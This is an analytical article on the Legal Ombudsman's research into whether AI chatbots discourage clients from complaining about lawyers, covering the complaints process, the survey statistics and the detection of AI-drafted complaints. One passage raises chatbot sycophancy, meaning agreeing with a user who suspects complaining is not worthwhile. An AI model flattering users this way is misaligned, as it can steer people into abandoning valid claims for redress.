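# The Legal Ombudsman's finding that AI puts more unhappy clients off complaining than it encourages

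## How complaints about lawyers work, and what the Ombudsman reported

On 1 October 2026 the Legal Ombudsman (LeO), the independent scheme that resolves complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, published research on how people use AI when they are unhappy with a service. Many ask an AI tool whether to complain. Of those who used AI to help them decide, 47% said it influenced them not to complain and 32% said it influenced them to go ahead. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, a news report for the trade site Legal Futures, quotes LeO describing this as "an informal form of pre-complaint 'triage'". Pre-complaint triage means using an AI tool to judge whether a grievance is worth a formal complaint.

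### The scheme and its powers

In the Legal Services Act 2007, Parliament created a board, the Office for Legal Complaints (OLC), and required it to set up the ombudsman scheme now run by LeO to settle disputes between consumers and their lawyers quickly, with little formality and outside the courts. The scheme opened in October 2010. The Legal Ombudsman's *Scheme Rules* (2023), in force since 1 April 2023, cover solicitors, barristers, licensed conveyancers, notaries and several smaller professions. Individuals, very small businesses, small charities and the beneficiaries of a will or trust can use the scheme. The complaint must concern a service that the lawyer provided to the complainant or for their benefit, or offered or refused them, so a house buyer cannot normally complain to LeO about the seller's solicitor. LeO handles only complaints about service, so if the papers suggest misconduct,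 the ombudsman passes that part to the lawyer's regulator.

An ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances", taking into account what a court might do but without any duty to follow it. The ombudsman can order an apology, corrective work, a smaller bill or compensation. The rules cap compensation and the cost of putting things right at £50,000 in total, excluding fee reductions. In *What happens when my complaint is investigated?*, LeO tells complainants that compensation is under £500 most of the time, and that larger sums usually require evidence of a direct financial loss. LeO awarded £3.7 million in remedies in 2025/26, according to its *Rising demand highlights opportunities to improve legal services*. It resolved about 8,200 complaints, so the average was roughly £450 per complaint, including those that ended with no award.

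Complainants pay nothing. A levy on the profession covers about 94% of LeO's income, and most of the rest comes from a £400 case fee charged to firms. A firm avoids the fee only if the complaint ends in its favour (or the client drops it) and the firm took all reasonable steps to resolve the matter itself. Lawyers have often suggested charging consumers, at least those who lose. The Office for Legal Complaints' *Consultation* (2026) rejects the idea because free access is a condition of belonging to the Ombudsman Association and because a charge would fall hardest on people who can use LeO only because it is free. Since complaining is free, clients are deterred instead by the time and effort it takes, a lack of nerve, and not knowing how to do it.

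### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a woman buys a flat and her solicitor never registers her as the owner. She finds out four years later, when she tries to sell.

She must first complain to the firm itself, which is known as a first-tier complaint. LeO will not ordinarily consider a complaint that has skipped this stage, although an ombudsman can make an exception, for instance where the firm refuses to consider the complaint or the relationship has broken down irretrievably. The firm has eight weeks to resolve the complaint. If its answer does not satisfy her, or it does not answer in that time, she can take a second-tier complaint to LeO.

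She has two time limits. The first is six months from the firm's final written response, but it applies only if the firm prominently told her in that response about LeO, how to contact it and the six-month deadline. The second is one year from the solicitor's failing, or from when she should reasonably have known there was cause to complain. Since nothing alerted her before the sale, her year starts then, and the four earlier years do not count against her. An ombudsman can extend either limit where that is fair and reasonable, and is likely to do so if she complained to the firm in time.

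The one-year limit replaced a six-year limit in April 2023. Legal Futures' *One in four complaints to Legal Ombudsman outside new time limits* (2023) reports that 27% of complaints were arriving late soon after the change, compared with 4% under the old rules. LeO used its discretion to investigate three-quarters of the late complaints it had assessed by then, mostly because they would have been in time under the old limit. An adviser, human or otherwise, who mentioned only the one-year limit would therefore quite often have misled clients whose late complaints LeO would still investigate.

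After she sends in the complaint form, initial checks can take up to 12 weeks, according to the Legal Ombudsman's guide for complainants. It can then take up to five weeks before a specialist team considers early resolution, which means settling the complaint informally without a full investigation. The team might negotiate a remedy between her and the firm, or tell her that the firm has already offered as much as LeO would be likely to get for her. More than half of complaints end at this stage, by the OLC's figures, at an average cost to LeO of about £500, compared with £2,000 for an investigation. But a complaint that never got a final response from the firm must go to full investigation, which is the slowest route. A quarter of the people who came to LeO in 2025/26 said they had received no such response.

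If early resolution fails, she joins the queue for an investigator. Most cases take nine to twelve months to reach an investigation, and the Legal Ombudsman's *How we resolve complaints*, written for law firms, says some complex ones may take 18 to 24 months. The investigation usually takes another three to six months. The investigator hears both sides, gathers evidence and tries to broker an agreement. If that fails, the investigator issues a written case decision, and the client and firm have 14 days to comment on it.

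Either side can then ask for an ombudsman's final decision, but simply disagreeing with the investigator does not guarantee one. Under the 2023 rules, the objection should raise new facts or evidence, or challenge the facts and evidence behind the investigator's findings, unless the ombudsman thinks a final decision is fair and reasonable anyway. LeO has no appeal stage, and the final decision binds the firm only if the client accepts it. If she accepts, she can no longer sue over the same matter. If she rejects the decision or does not reply, she keeps whatever legal claim she had.

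LeO can also drop a case at several points. An ombudsman may dismiss a complaint that has no reasonable prospect of success, or one where the client suffered no significant loss, distress or inconvenience. An ombudsman may also dismiss a complaint if investigating it would be a disproportionate use of their time, and the rules expressly allow them to consider its complexity and the amount of evidence when deciding this.

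Some of this will probably change on 1 April 2027. In June 2026 the OLC proposed that complainants should have to show how the poor service affected them, that LeO should refuse complaints about failings more than 12 years old, and that nearly everyone should use the online form. Firms would pay more the longer a case ran, from £200 at early resolution to £1,500 after a final decision. Rose (2026) reports in *'Polluter pays' means profession set to pay less for LeO* that the OLC decided in November to go ahead. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the profession's regulators, still has to approve the rules, and the Lord Chancellor has to approve the fees. Pearson, LeO's deputy chief ombudsman, denies in *Consultation Q&A Series* that having to explain the impact is an extra hurdle. But the consultation document says clear standards at the outset are meant to "encourage some customers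 to reflect" on whether LeO can give them what they want, so LeO would be triaging complaints too.

If a chatbot warned our flat buyer of a long wait and a modest award, it would be describing the scheme accurately, and she might reasonably decide not to complain. It would have much less basis for telling her she was bound to lose. Rose notes that LeO found poor service in 72% of the complaints that reached an investigative outcome in 2025/26. That figure is not the chance of success for a grievance picked at random, because weak complaints may fall away earlier and firms settle some of the strong ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that complaining about a lawyer is usually hopeless.

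### Clients who never complain

Long before chatbots existed, many unhappy clients did not complain. The best regular measure of this is the annual survey by the Legal Services Consumer Panel, a statutory body that represents users of legal services. In 2026, 40% of dissatisfied clients had taken no action, up from 28% a year earlier, while the share who complained formally to their firm fell from 20% to 14%. These figures come from Legal Futures' *Most consumers think they should keep interest from client accounts*.

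That jump is not necessarily due to AI, since the Law Gazette reported an earlier rise from 35% to 49% in a single year. The 2026 survey had 3,802 respondents, but most clients are content with their lawyer, so far fewer people answered the questions put only to dissatisfied clients, and percentages based on small groups can swing widely. The surveys support a rough estimate that between a quarter and a half of dissatisfied clients take no action. Lawyers also seem to be harder to complain about than other businesses. In a year when the panel put the share of dissatisfied clients who took no action at 44%, the Law Gazette gave the equivalent for services as a whole as 27%.

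Part of the explanation is that many clients don't know how to complain. Only 51% of clients in the 2026 survey said they knew how, and some of them may have been mistaken. An earlier survey also found 51%, but the Law Gazette reported that fewer than half of that group would have gone to the firm first, which is the correct procedure. That was about a quarter of all clients.

It is also awkward to complain to the lawyer who let you down, who may still be handling your divorce or house purchase. In the panel's 2024 survey, covered by Today's Family Lawyer (2024), 33% of clients would not trust their provider to handle a complaint properly and 28% feared that complaining would affect their bill. A year later, when the survey offered new answer options, 27% said they would rather have a third party complain for them and 25% worried about how the provider would react, according to Legal Futures'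 *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services*. In an older survey for the Competition and Markets Authority, unhappy clients mostly thought that complaining would take too long or achieve too little, according to Legal Futures' *Consumers “generally satisfied” with legal services providers, key survey finds*.

Sociologists of law commonly describe the path from harm to complaint as "Naming, Blaming, Claiming", after the subtitle of a 1980–81 article by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat. Naming is noticing that an experience has harmed you. Blaming is holding somebody responsible for the harm, which turns it into a grievance. Claiming is taking the grievance to that person and asking for redress. People drop out at every step, so the disputes that reach an ombudsman or a court are a small and unrepresentative share. Our flat buyer names the harm when she learns that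 she is not the registered owner, blames the solicitor (she might have blamed the Land Registry) and claims when she writes to the firm. With legal work, even naming is difficult because a client often cannot tell a normal delay from a negligent one.

Pre-complaint triage acts at the last step. Somebody who asks a chatbot "should I make a complaint about my solicitor?" has already noticed a harm and found someone to blame, but has yet to decide whether to claim. The reasons clients give for not complaining also concern this step, so advice could plausibly change their decision. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat argued that advisers, especially lawyers, strongly influence what becomes of a grievance. A client who has fallen out with her lawyer has lost the obvious person to ask, and LeO tells complainants that it cannot give legal advice or opinions. A chatbot is free and immediately available, and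 she can consult it without the firm knowing.

AI could also influence clients before they consider complaining. A client who asks whether five months is a normal time for a house purchase may learn that it is, and never form a grievance, or may learn that something has gone wrong. Neither conversation is what LeO means by triage, and its figures on AI use exclude people who never considered a complaint.

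### Three uses of AI, and three sources of evidence

People use AI to decide whether to complain and to draft their complaints. They also use it to learn how to complain, including whom to write to first, how long the firm has to respond, and when LeO will step in. By July 2026, drafting with AI was common enough for LeO to issue guidance to firms, *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026). An AI-assisted complaint is one that an AI tool helped to plan, draft or answer.

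These uses can have different effects on the number of complaints. Advice on whether to complain can encourage or discourage people. Help with the procedure should mostly add complaints, because half of clients are unsure of it, although it may also stop some people from going to LeO too soon. Help with drafting removes much of the work, and affects both whether people complain and how their complaints read. Advice from AI could therefore put more people off complaining than it encourages, while AI could still increase the number or length of complaints LeO receives. The 37% rise in new complaints in 2025/26 does not by itself contradict the finding.

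LeO's report, *AI and complaints: removing barriers, reinforcing divides?*, draws on a survey, a review of LeO's own files and a review of existing literature. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,196 adults about complaints against regulated services in general, not only lawyers. For the file review, LeO took 100 complaint files at random from all areas of law and a further 100 about residential conveyancing. These files cover only people who complained, so the finding that AI puts people off complaining rests on the survey answers.

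## The survey: does AI talk people out of complaining?

LeO had expected AI to bring it more complaints. The Office for Legal Complaints' *Business Plan and Budget 2026-27* cites "emerging evidence" that generative AI was increasing both the number of complaints and the detail in them, and predicts that both trends will continue. It also suggests that AI, like the rising cost of living, may make consumers more willing to complain. But after the October research, Rose reports, LeO concluded that complaint numbers will not necessarily rise in line with AI use. That conclusion is based largely on two percentages from the Ipsos survey, the 47% whom AI influenced not to complain and the 32% whom it influenced to complain.

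### How many people the percentages describe

Of the 2,196 adults in the survey, 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past 12 months. Of them, 54% had used an AI tool to help. The two headline percentages apply only to those AI users who had asked for help deciding whether to complain.

All of these percentages come from Rose's article in Legal Futures, which does not give the wording of the questions, the dates of the fieldwork or how Ipsos weighted the answers. It also does not give the number of respondents behind the headline figures of 47% and 32%, though simple multiplication gives an upper limit.

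| Group | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | | 2,196 |
| Made or considered a formal complaint in the past 12 months | 22% of adults | 483 |
| Used AI to help with it | 54% of those 483 | 261 |
| Used AI to help decide whether to complain | not given | at most 261 |
| Said AI influenced them not to complain | 47% of the deciders | at most 123 |
| Said AI influenced them to complain | 32% of the deciders | at most 84 |

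The survey covered more than 2,000 people, but its headline result is based on at most 261 of them. The true number is almost certainly smaller, because some people will have used AI only to draft a complaint they had already decided to make, or to find out where to send it.

The table also shows the most that AI could have changed the behaviour of the whole group. Even if all 261 AI users had asked it whether to complain, those it put off would outnumber those it encouraged by about 39, or 8% of the 483 people who had made or considered a complaint. If only half of them had asked, it would be 4%. Other causes of year-to-year changes in complaint numbers could easily hide an effect of that size.

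Ipsos also found that 75% of AI users agreed that AI helped them understand complaints processes and feel more confident and better equipped to complain. This result covers everyone who used AI for a complaint, about 261 people, so sampling error alone would put the true figure somewhere between 70% and 80%. The 75% may also be somewhat too high, because people answering surveys tend to agree with statements put to them.

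Most people said AI left them better equipped to complain, yet 47% of those who used it to decide whether to complain said it influenced them not to, more than said it encouraged them. This is partly because the two results describe different groups. If fewer than about 140 people used AI to decide, it is possible that nobody said both that AI made them better equipped and that it influenced them not to complain. If all 261 did, at least 22% of them must have said both. The two answers are compatible, because someone can learn how the process works, feel able to go through it, and decide that it is not worth the trouble.

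### Is the 15-point gap real?

The gap between 47% and 32% is 15 percentage points. Whether chance could have produced it depends on the missing base size.

The calculation is short. Give each person who used AI to decide a score of +1 if it influenced them not to complain, −1 if it influenced them to complain, and 0 if neither. The average score is 0.47 − 0.32 = 0.15, which is the gap. The average of the squared scores is 0.47 + 0.32 = 0.79, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is therefore 0.79 − 0.15² = 0.7675, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.876. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% confidence interval is

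0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.876 / √*n*

The second term shrinks to 0.15 when *n* is about 131. Below that, the interval includes zero.

| People who used AI to decide | As a share of the 261 AI users | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 261 | 100% | 4 to 26 |
| 200 | 77% | 3 to 27 |
| 150 | 57% | 1 to 29 |
| 131 | 50% | 0 to 30 |
| 100 | 38% | −2 to 32 |
| 50 | 19% | −9 to 39 |

A negative number in the last column would mean that AI encouraged more people than it put off. So the claim that AI puts off more people than it encourages passes the usual statistical test only if at least half of the AI users had asked it whether to complain. That is possible, but we can't assume it, because drafting is also an obvious use for a chatbot.

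The threshold is approximate for two reasons. First, the published percentages are rounded, so the unrounded gap could be between 14 and 16 points, which puts the threshold between about 115 and 151 people. Second, the formula treats the respondents as a simple random sample. Pollsters usually weight answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Uneven weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If weighting reduced the effective sample size by a third, 261 people would provide only as much information as 174, and Ipsos would need nearly 200 deciders to rule out a gap of zero.

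The gap is still decent evidence of a real difference, though weaker than the headline "more likely not to complain" implies. With 100 deciders, 15 points would still be the best estimate, and if there were no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would turn up only about one time in eleven.

The 47% figure is more reliable than the comparison between the two groups. Even if only 100 respondents had asked AI whether to complain, which is a pessimistic guess, the confidence interval would run from about 37% to 57%. More than a third of the people who asked would still say AI steered them away. That counts against the view that chatbots only encourage complaints, whichever group turns out to be larger.

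### What "influenced" can and cannot establish

The main problem is that people were reporting on their own decisions, and a bigger sample would not fix that. To know whether AI reduces complaints, we would need to know what the same people would have done without it. Someone who says AI influenced her not to complain might have been about to send the letter, or she might have been looking for permission to drop the matter.

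Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether to complain. Without it, 70 would have let the matter drop and 30 would have complained. The chatbot talks ten of the 70 into complaining and nobody out of it, so 60 people drop the matter and 40 complain. Suppose also that 79% of each group say the chatbot influenced their decision. Then 47 people say it influenced them not to complain, and 32 say it influenced them to complain. Those are the percentages LeO published, yet in this invented example the chatbot increased complaints by a third.

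The conclusion reverses if we change one assumption. If 50 of the 100 would have complained anyway and the chatbot talked ten of them out of it, we again get 60 who drop the matter, 40 who complain and the same survey result, but the chatbot has cut complaints by a fifth. If the same 40 would have complained with or without the chatbot, it changed nothing, and the percentages are still 47 and 32.

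How to interpret this finding therefore depends on what undecided people do when they have no AI to ask. In the Legal Services Consumer Panel's 2026 survey, only 14% of dissatisfied legal clients complained formally to their firm, which suggests that dropping the matter is very common. People considering a formal complaint are presumably more determined than the average dissatisfied client, so more than 14% of them would probably complain. But it would not be surprising if most of them, left to themselves, still did not. In that case, even a chatbot that had no effect would be credited with discouraging more complaints than it encouraged.

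People might credit AI with a decision they were going to make anyway because it gives them arguments for it. Someone already inclined to give up asks whether complaining is worth it, gets a list of drawbacks, and remembers the list as the reason. Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or validate its user, would add to this, since a question like "it's probably not worth complaining, is it?" invites agreement.

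People who gave up on complaining may also be more likely to attribute their decision to AI than people who complained. Those who complained can point to what the firm did, while those who gave up may find it more comfortable to say "the AI told me I had no case" than "I couldn't face it". If so, the survey would overstate discouragement relative to encouragement. This is speculation, and the bias could run the other way if people who gave up prefer to think that they made up their own minds.

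Psychologists have long distrusted this kind of self-report. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it. People who consult a chatbot at least know that they consulted it, so their reports are more useful than the shoppers'. They can say fairly reliably whether the advice favoured complaining, but their accounts of how much it influenced them are less reliable.

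It is also unclear what respondents took "not to complain" to mean. The survey was about formal complaints, but dissatisfied clients have other options. In the Consumer Panel's 2026 survey, 40% of them took no action and 14% complained formally to the firm, so nearly half did something else. A chatbot might suggest ringing the solicitor for an explanation first, or finding another one. It might tell a client who was about to write to LeO that she has to go to the firm first, and she might then settle the matter by phone. All of these clients could truthfully say that AI influenced them not to make a formal complaint, even if some got what they wanted.

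### Who is in the survey and who is missing

The term "regulated service" would ordinarily cover banks, insurers and energy suppliers as well as lawyers. Far more people deal with a bank or an energy supplier each year than with a lawyer, so complaints about lawyers can only have made up a small part of the answers.

The survey probably contains very few complaints about lawyers. The Office for Legal Complaints puts satisfaction with legal services at 88%. If all 2,196 adults had used a lawyer during the year, about 264 would not have been satisfied, and if 14% of those complained formally, the survey would contain about 37 formal complaints about lawyers. Most adults do not use a lawyer in a typical year, so the real number would be a fraction of that. Including people who considered complaining about a lawyer but decided against it would raise the number, but probably not enough for a separate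 estimate of how often AI puts off lawyers' clients.

The general result might carry over to lawyers, but there are reasons to doubt it. A bank customer who spots a wrong charge can usually describe the problem to a chatbot in two sentences. A client who suspects that her solicitor mishandled a lease has to explain documents she may not understand, and she may leave out the fact that matters. Legal Futures' *Lack of trust preventing consumers from complaining to law firms* reports that some clients don't trust their firm enough to complain to it. A chatbot might help by explaining that there is an independent ombudsman, or it might give a nervous client another reason to stay quiet. An average across all regulated services doesn't show which happens more often.

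The survey also leaves out anyone who never considered a complaint, which probably hides some of the discouragement. If a chatbot reassures a client that her slow house purchase is normal, she never thinks of complaining and isn't counted. If it instead alerts her to a problem, she may start to consider a complaint, which would put her among the 22%.

Memory may also lead the survey to undercount the people AI put off. Someone who asked a chatbot about complaining and dropped the idea ten minutes later may not remember, nearly a year on, that she ever "considered a formal complaint", while someone who went through with one will remember it. But the survey may overcount the people AI put off because of how people assign credit for their decisions. The published figures give no good way to tell which error is larger.

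About 222 of the 483 people had made or considered a complaint without using AI. If Ipsos recorded which of the 483 went on to complain, LeO could learn a little by comparing the share who complained among AI users with the share among everyone else. The comparison would be far from perfect, because AI users are younger, better educated and better off on average, and because some people turn to AI only after deciding to complain. Still, it would be based on what people did rather than their theories of why they did it.

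### Sensible advice or lost redress?

LeO does not take a side on whether it would be bad if AI put more people off complaining than it encouraged. Legal Futures raised the possibility in its headline that this "might not be bad". Rose quotes LeO as having "no insight into the nature of the guidance provided by AI", and LeO adds that it does not know whether the guidance led to fair outcomes.

On one reading, AI is putting people off complaints that would have failed anyway. For example, a man whose house purchase fell through might want to complain to LeO about the seller's solicitor. LeO would normally turn him away because he was never that solicitor's client. A chatbot that explains this saves him from filling in a form and waiting several weeks, and it saves LeO some work. A good adviser would have told him the same thing, and he could get this from a chatbot free of charge, late in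 the evening.

On the other reading, people with good complaints are giving up. For example, the flat buyer whose solicitor never registered her as the owner might type that her solicitor made a mistake four years ago and ask if she can still complain. A chatbot working from an outline of the rules might reply that the time limit is one year and she is too late. That would be wrong, because she found out only when she tried to sell, but she did not mention this and the chatbot did not check. LeO notes more generally that incomplete information and poor prompts can affect what AI produces. The flat buyer would tell Ipsos that AI influenced her not to complain, as would the man with the failed purchase, and the survey would count both in the same 47%.

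Many cases won't fit either reading neatly, because a complaint can be justified and still not be worth making. A client whose solicitor ignored her emails for two months has received poor service, but she may get only an apology and a small sum after a long wait. The Office for Legal Complaints expects customer wait times of roughly 330 to 390 days by the end of 2026-27. If she decides not to complain because of that wait, she hasn't been wrongly put off, unless the wait was all she was told about. In that case she has been misled by omission, because around half of the complaints LeO resolves end in early resolution, which took 63 days on average in the first three quarters of 2025-26. We should therefore call a complaint wrongly abandoned only if the service was poor and the client would have gone ahead had she known the facts.

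The two mistakes also harm different people. A client who takes a hopeless complaint to LeO loses some time, but most of the burden falls on the firm and LeO, whereas a client who abandons a good complaint bears nearly all of the loss herself. For most clients that might be a few hundred pounds, although for our flat buyer it could be the sale of her home. Abandoned complaints also do wider harm, because LeO can't use them to show firms where their service goes wrong. An ombudsman with a long queue has some reason to welcome the first reading, so it should be careful about assuming it.

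LeO's casework can't show whether AI is deterring mostly weak complaints or good and weak ones alike. In 2025/26, LeO found poor service in 72% of the complaints it investigated. That share should rise if AI is deterring mostly weak complaints, and stay the same if it is deterring both kinds equally. But AI also encourages some people to complain and changes how others present their case, and firms settle many complaints before anyone investigates. Any of these could raise or lower the share.

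To get better data, researchers could recruit people who are thinking of complaining, collect their chatbot transcripts with consent, and ask experienced complaint handlers to assess each grievance from the case documents without seeing the chatbot's advice. That would show how often AI advises against complaints that the handlers think are sound, though not whether the advice changed what anyone did.

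To find that out, the researchers would need an experiment. They could give a randomly chosen half of several hundred people with a current grievance access to a chatbot, give the other half a plain leaflet on how to complain, and follow both groups until their complaints ended. They would then compare how many complaints each group made and how many succeeded. If the chatbot group made fewer complaints but won just as many, AI would be filtering out the weak ones. If the chatbot group also won fewer, people would be giving up complaints they should have made. The experiment would need many participants and would be slow because of LeO's queue, but it would answer the question that the word "influenced" leaves open.

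In the meantime, LeO could take the cheaper step of adding a question to its online complaint form, which it already wants nearly everyone to use from April 2027. The form could ask whether the person had consulted AI about complaining and what the AI had advised. Some complainants will have gone ahead against the AI's advice, and LeO will eventually find out how their cases turn out. If it found poor service in most of them, that would suggest that people who followed similar advice had been badly advised too. The evidence would be imperfect, because people who ignore discouragement probably have stronger cases than those who give up.

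Few people seem to be collecting this kind of data anywhere in the justice system. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a Cambridge academic's review of how AI is changing the system. The review found that only operational efficiency was being measured, not whether AI helps people deal with their legal problems. LeO has gone further than most, since it at least asked consumers how AI had affected their decisions.

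## What complaint files reveal about AI use

LeO reviewed 200 of its own complaint files, and Rose reports that 51% showed evidence of AI use. The files contain what people actually wrote, so this figure doesn't depend on people remembering that they used AI and being willing to say so, as the survey does. The survey's figure was close, at 54%, but it measures something different. Someone who asks a chatbot about time limits and then writes her own letter counts as an AI user in the survey, but her file won't show it.

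### Which files the 51% covers

Rose gives a single figure, 51%, without saying whether it covers only the 100 random files from all areas of law or also the 100 about residential conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling homes. It could mean 51 files out of 100 or 102 out of 200.

If the figure describes the random sample, it is an estimate for LeO's whole caseload, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 61%. If it describes all 200 files, the interval narrows to about 44% to 58%, but the files no longer reflect LeO's usual mix of work. Conveyancing accounts for 36% of the complaints LeO accepts, according to the Legal Ombudsman's *2025/26 annual complaints data and insight*, so about 36 of the 100 random files should concern it. Adding the other 100 files, which all concern conveyancing, would bring its share of the combined sample to 68%.

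That would distort the result if AI use differs between areas of law. If 57% of conveyancing files and 38% of the others showed signs of AI, the combined sample would give 51%, but the share across LeO's caseload would be 45%. If the figures were instead 45% for conveyancing and 64% for the others, the combined sample would still give 51%, but the caseload share would be 57%. "About half" is a fair summary in any of these cases, as long as the reviewers could recognise AI use.

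The 51% is also a share of files, and by the time LeO investigates, a file may hold a letter to the firm, the firm's reply, a complaint form and a year of emails. One email drafted with AI might put the whole file in the 51%. Firms can also use AI to write their replies, although the signs Rose lists mostly concern complainants.

### The signs of AI use

Rose gives three examples of what LeO took as evidence of AI use: excessive formatting such as bold text, legal references or regulatory requirements that LeO could not substantiate, and complaints with no clear or practical request for a remedy.

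Bold headings and bullet points are an unreliable sign that someone used a chatbot to write a complaint. Chatbots tend to produce them, but so do people who write reports for a living and people who copy a template letter from a consumer website. A chatbot's draft also loses its formatting when somebody pastes it into a plain-text form.

An unsupported legal reference is better evidence that a client used AI, especially if the case or rule does not exist, since few people invent a court judgment by themselves. A misquoted rule is weaker evidence, because clients were misremembering the law and repeating bad advice from internet forums long before ChatGPT. Looking for unsupported references also misses everyone whose chatbot got the law right, and it will identify a smaller share of chatbot users as chatbots make fewer mistakes.

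A missing practical request seems the least reliable of the three signs. Angry people often describe everything that went wrong and forget to say what they want, or they want something LeO can't give them, such as the end of the solicitor's career. A chatbot asked to draft a complaint will often add a list of demands without being told to. Without other signs, a missing request might equally suggest that a person wrote the complaint alone.

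Two of these three signs are also faults in a complaint. A reviewer who relied on them would tend to miss a short, accurate AI-drafted letter that asks for £300 and an apology, and might wrongly flag a rambling letter that a client wrote without AI. The review could therefore get the amount of AI use roughly right and still make AI's effect on complaints look worse than it is.

### Correcting for detection errors

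We can work out how much such mistakes would change the 51%. Sensitivity is the share of files with AI use that reviewers correctly flag. Specificity is the share of files without AI use that they correctly leave unflagged. The files that reviewers flag are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives

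true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers flag 51% of files as involving AI, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85% (both rates are invented for illustration). The true share is then (0.51 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. In 100 files, 60 of which involve AI, the reviewers would spot 45 of those 60 and wrongly flag 6 of the other 40, which makes 51.

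Other error rates give very different answers for the same 51%.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share of files with AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 51% |
| 75% | 85% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 35% |
| 60% | 95% | 84% |

Reviewers overstate AI use if they flag files too readily and understate it if they are too cautious. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides the estimate by a number smaller than one. In the worked example, a margin of error of about 10 points either way on 100 files grows to about 16.

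Rose does not report error rates for LeO's reviewers, but LeO could easily measure their specificity. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so hardly anyone used a chatbot to write a complaint before then. If LeO still has files from 2021, it could mix some of them with recent ones, remove the dates, and count how many of the old files the reviewers flag. Nearly all of those flags would be false alarms. Sensitivity is harder to measure because LeO would need files where it knew the client had used AI, perhaps because the client had said so.

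### Other collections of complaints

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms in the UK, has also looked for AI in its cases. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), writes that in a small sample, up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. He does not give the sample's size.

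Those replies come late in a case, after the ombudsman service has told both sides its first view. People who accept that view have little reason to write at length, so the replies probably over-represent people who are still arguing. The share of all complainants who use AI could therefore be smaller than a third. Harris also describes claims management companies and lawyers using AI on consumers' behalf. In the most extreme cases, they answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages containing many errors. Some of the worst AI-assisted material thus comes from paid professionals, and a review that attributed all of it to consumers would be wrong.

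American researchers have much more text to work with. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency, forwards complaints to financial companies for a response, and from 2015 it published many of them in the consumer's own words. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 of these complaints from January 2022 to August 2024.

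The researchers estimated how much of the text in each month's complaints was AI-written, without trying to classify individual complaints. They took complaints from 2021 and had a language model reduce each one to bullet points, then expand it into full text again. This gave them human and AI versions of the same kind of writing, and they counted how often each word appeared in each set. They then sampled up to 2,000 complaints from each later month and calculated which mixture of human and AI text best matched the words in them.

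The estimated share of complaint text written with AI rose to 15.3% in August 2023 and then slowly to 17.7% in August 2024. The estimate was made sentence by sentence and is a share of the text, although it is often rounded to 18% and described as a share of complaints. The share of complaints containing some AI text could be higher if many people used AI for only a paragraph or two.

Liang and colleagues also tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, and its estimates were consistently about two percentage points too high. It gave 1.8% when the mixture contained no AI text and 19.4% when it contained 17.5%. Correcting for this would lower the August 2024 figure to about 16%. However, the method can miss AI text that people have edited heavily or that newer models have produced, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound. The slow growth after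 August 2023 may therefore mean that people had stopped taking up AI, or that AI text had become harder to recognise.

A second team obtained a much lower figure from the same database. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, used a commercial detector to score each complaint and counted only those that scored at least 99%. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met this threshold. It produced almost no false alarms on complaints written before ChatGPT, but presumably missed many that people wrote partly with AI. The preprint, Shin, Kim and Shin (2023), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, reports that a second detector matched the first 94.1% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two detectors can easily match on the large majority of complaints that are plainly written by people. If each flagged 10% of complaints,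 the second would still miss about three in ten of those flagged by the first.

Neither figure can safely be applied to 2026. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and 88% of them concerned credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary of the bureau's annual report. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers* (McKenna, 2026), a fraud commentator's analysis of 3.8 million published complaints, found that three in five of those from 2025 matched another word for word. If an AI tool wrote a popular template, a detector would count it thousands of times, even though most senders may never have used a chatbot. Outside researchers will also struggle to produce newer estimates, because the bureau announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing the complaints'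 text, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026) reports.

More recent evidence comes from American courts, where a "complaint" is the document that starts a lawsuit. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers had filed in federal civil cases up to September 2025. He scored each one on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. From the share of freely written complaints that scored highly after ChatGPT's release, he subtracted the share of older ones that scored just as highly, which left 13.9%. LeO could run the same kind of check on its old files. The share of high-scoring complaints rose along with the number of ChatGPT users into 2025, so the levelling-off that Liang and colleagues saw may not have lasted.

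| Source | Period | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeO, reported by Rose | Published October 2026 | Complaint files with signs of AI use | 51% |
| Financial Ombudsman Service, reported by Harris | Published March 2026 | Replies to initial assessments | Up to a third |
| Liang and colleagues | August 2024 | Text of US financial complaints | 17.7% |
| Shin and colleagues | March 2024 | US financial complaints scoring at least 99% | 9.8% |
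| Cohen-Sasson | December 2022 to September 2025 | Freely written US court complaints, above the earlier baseline | 13.9% |

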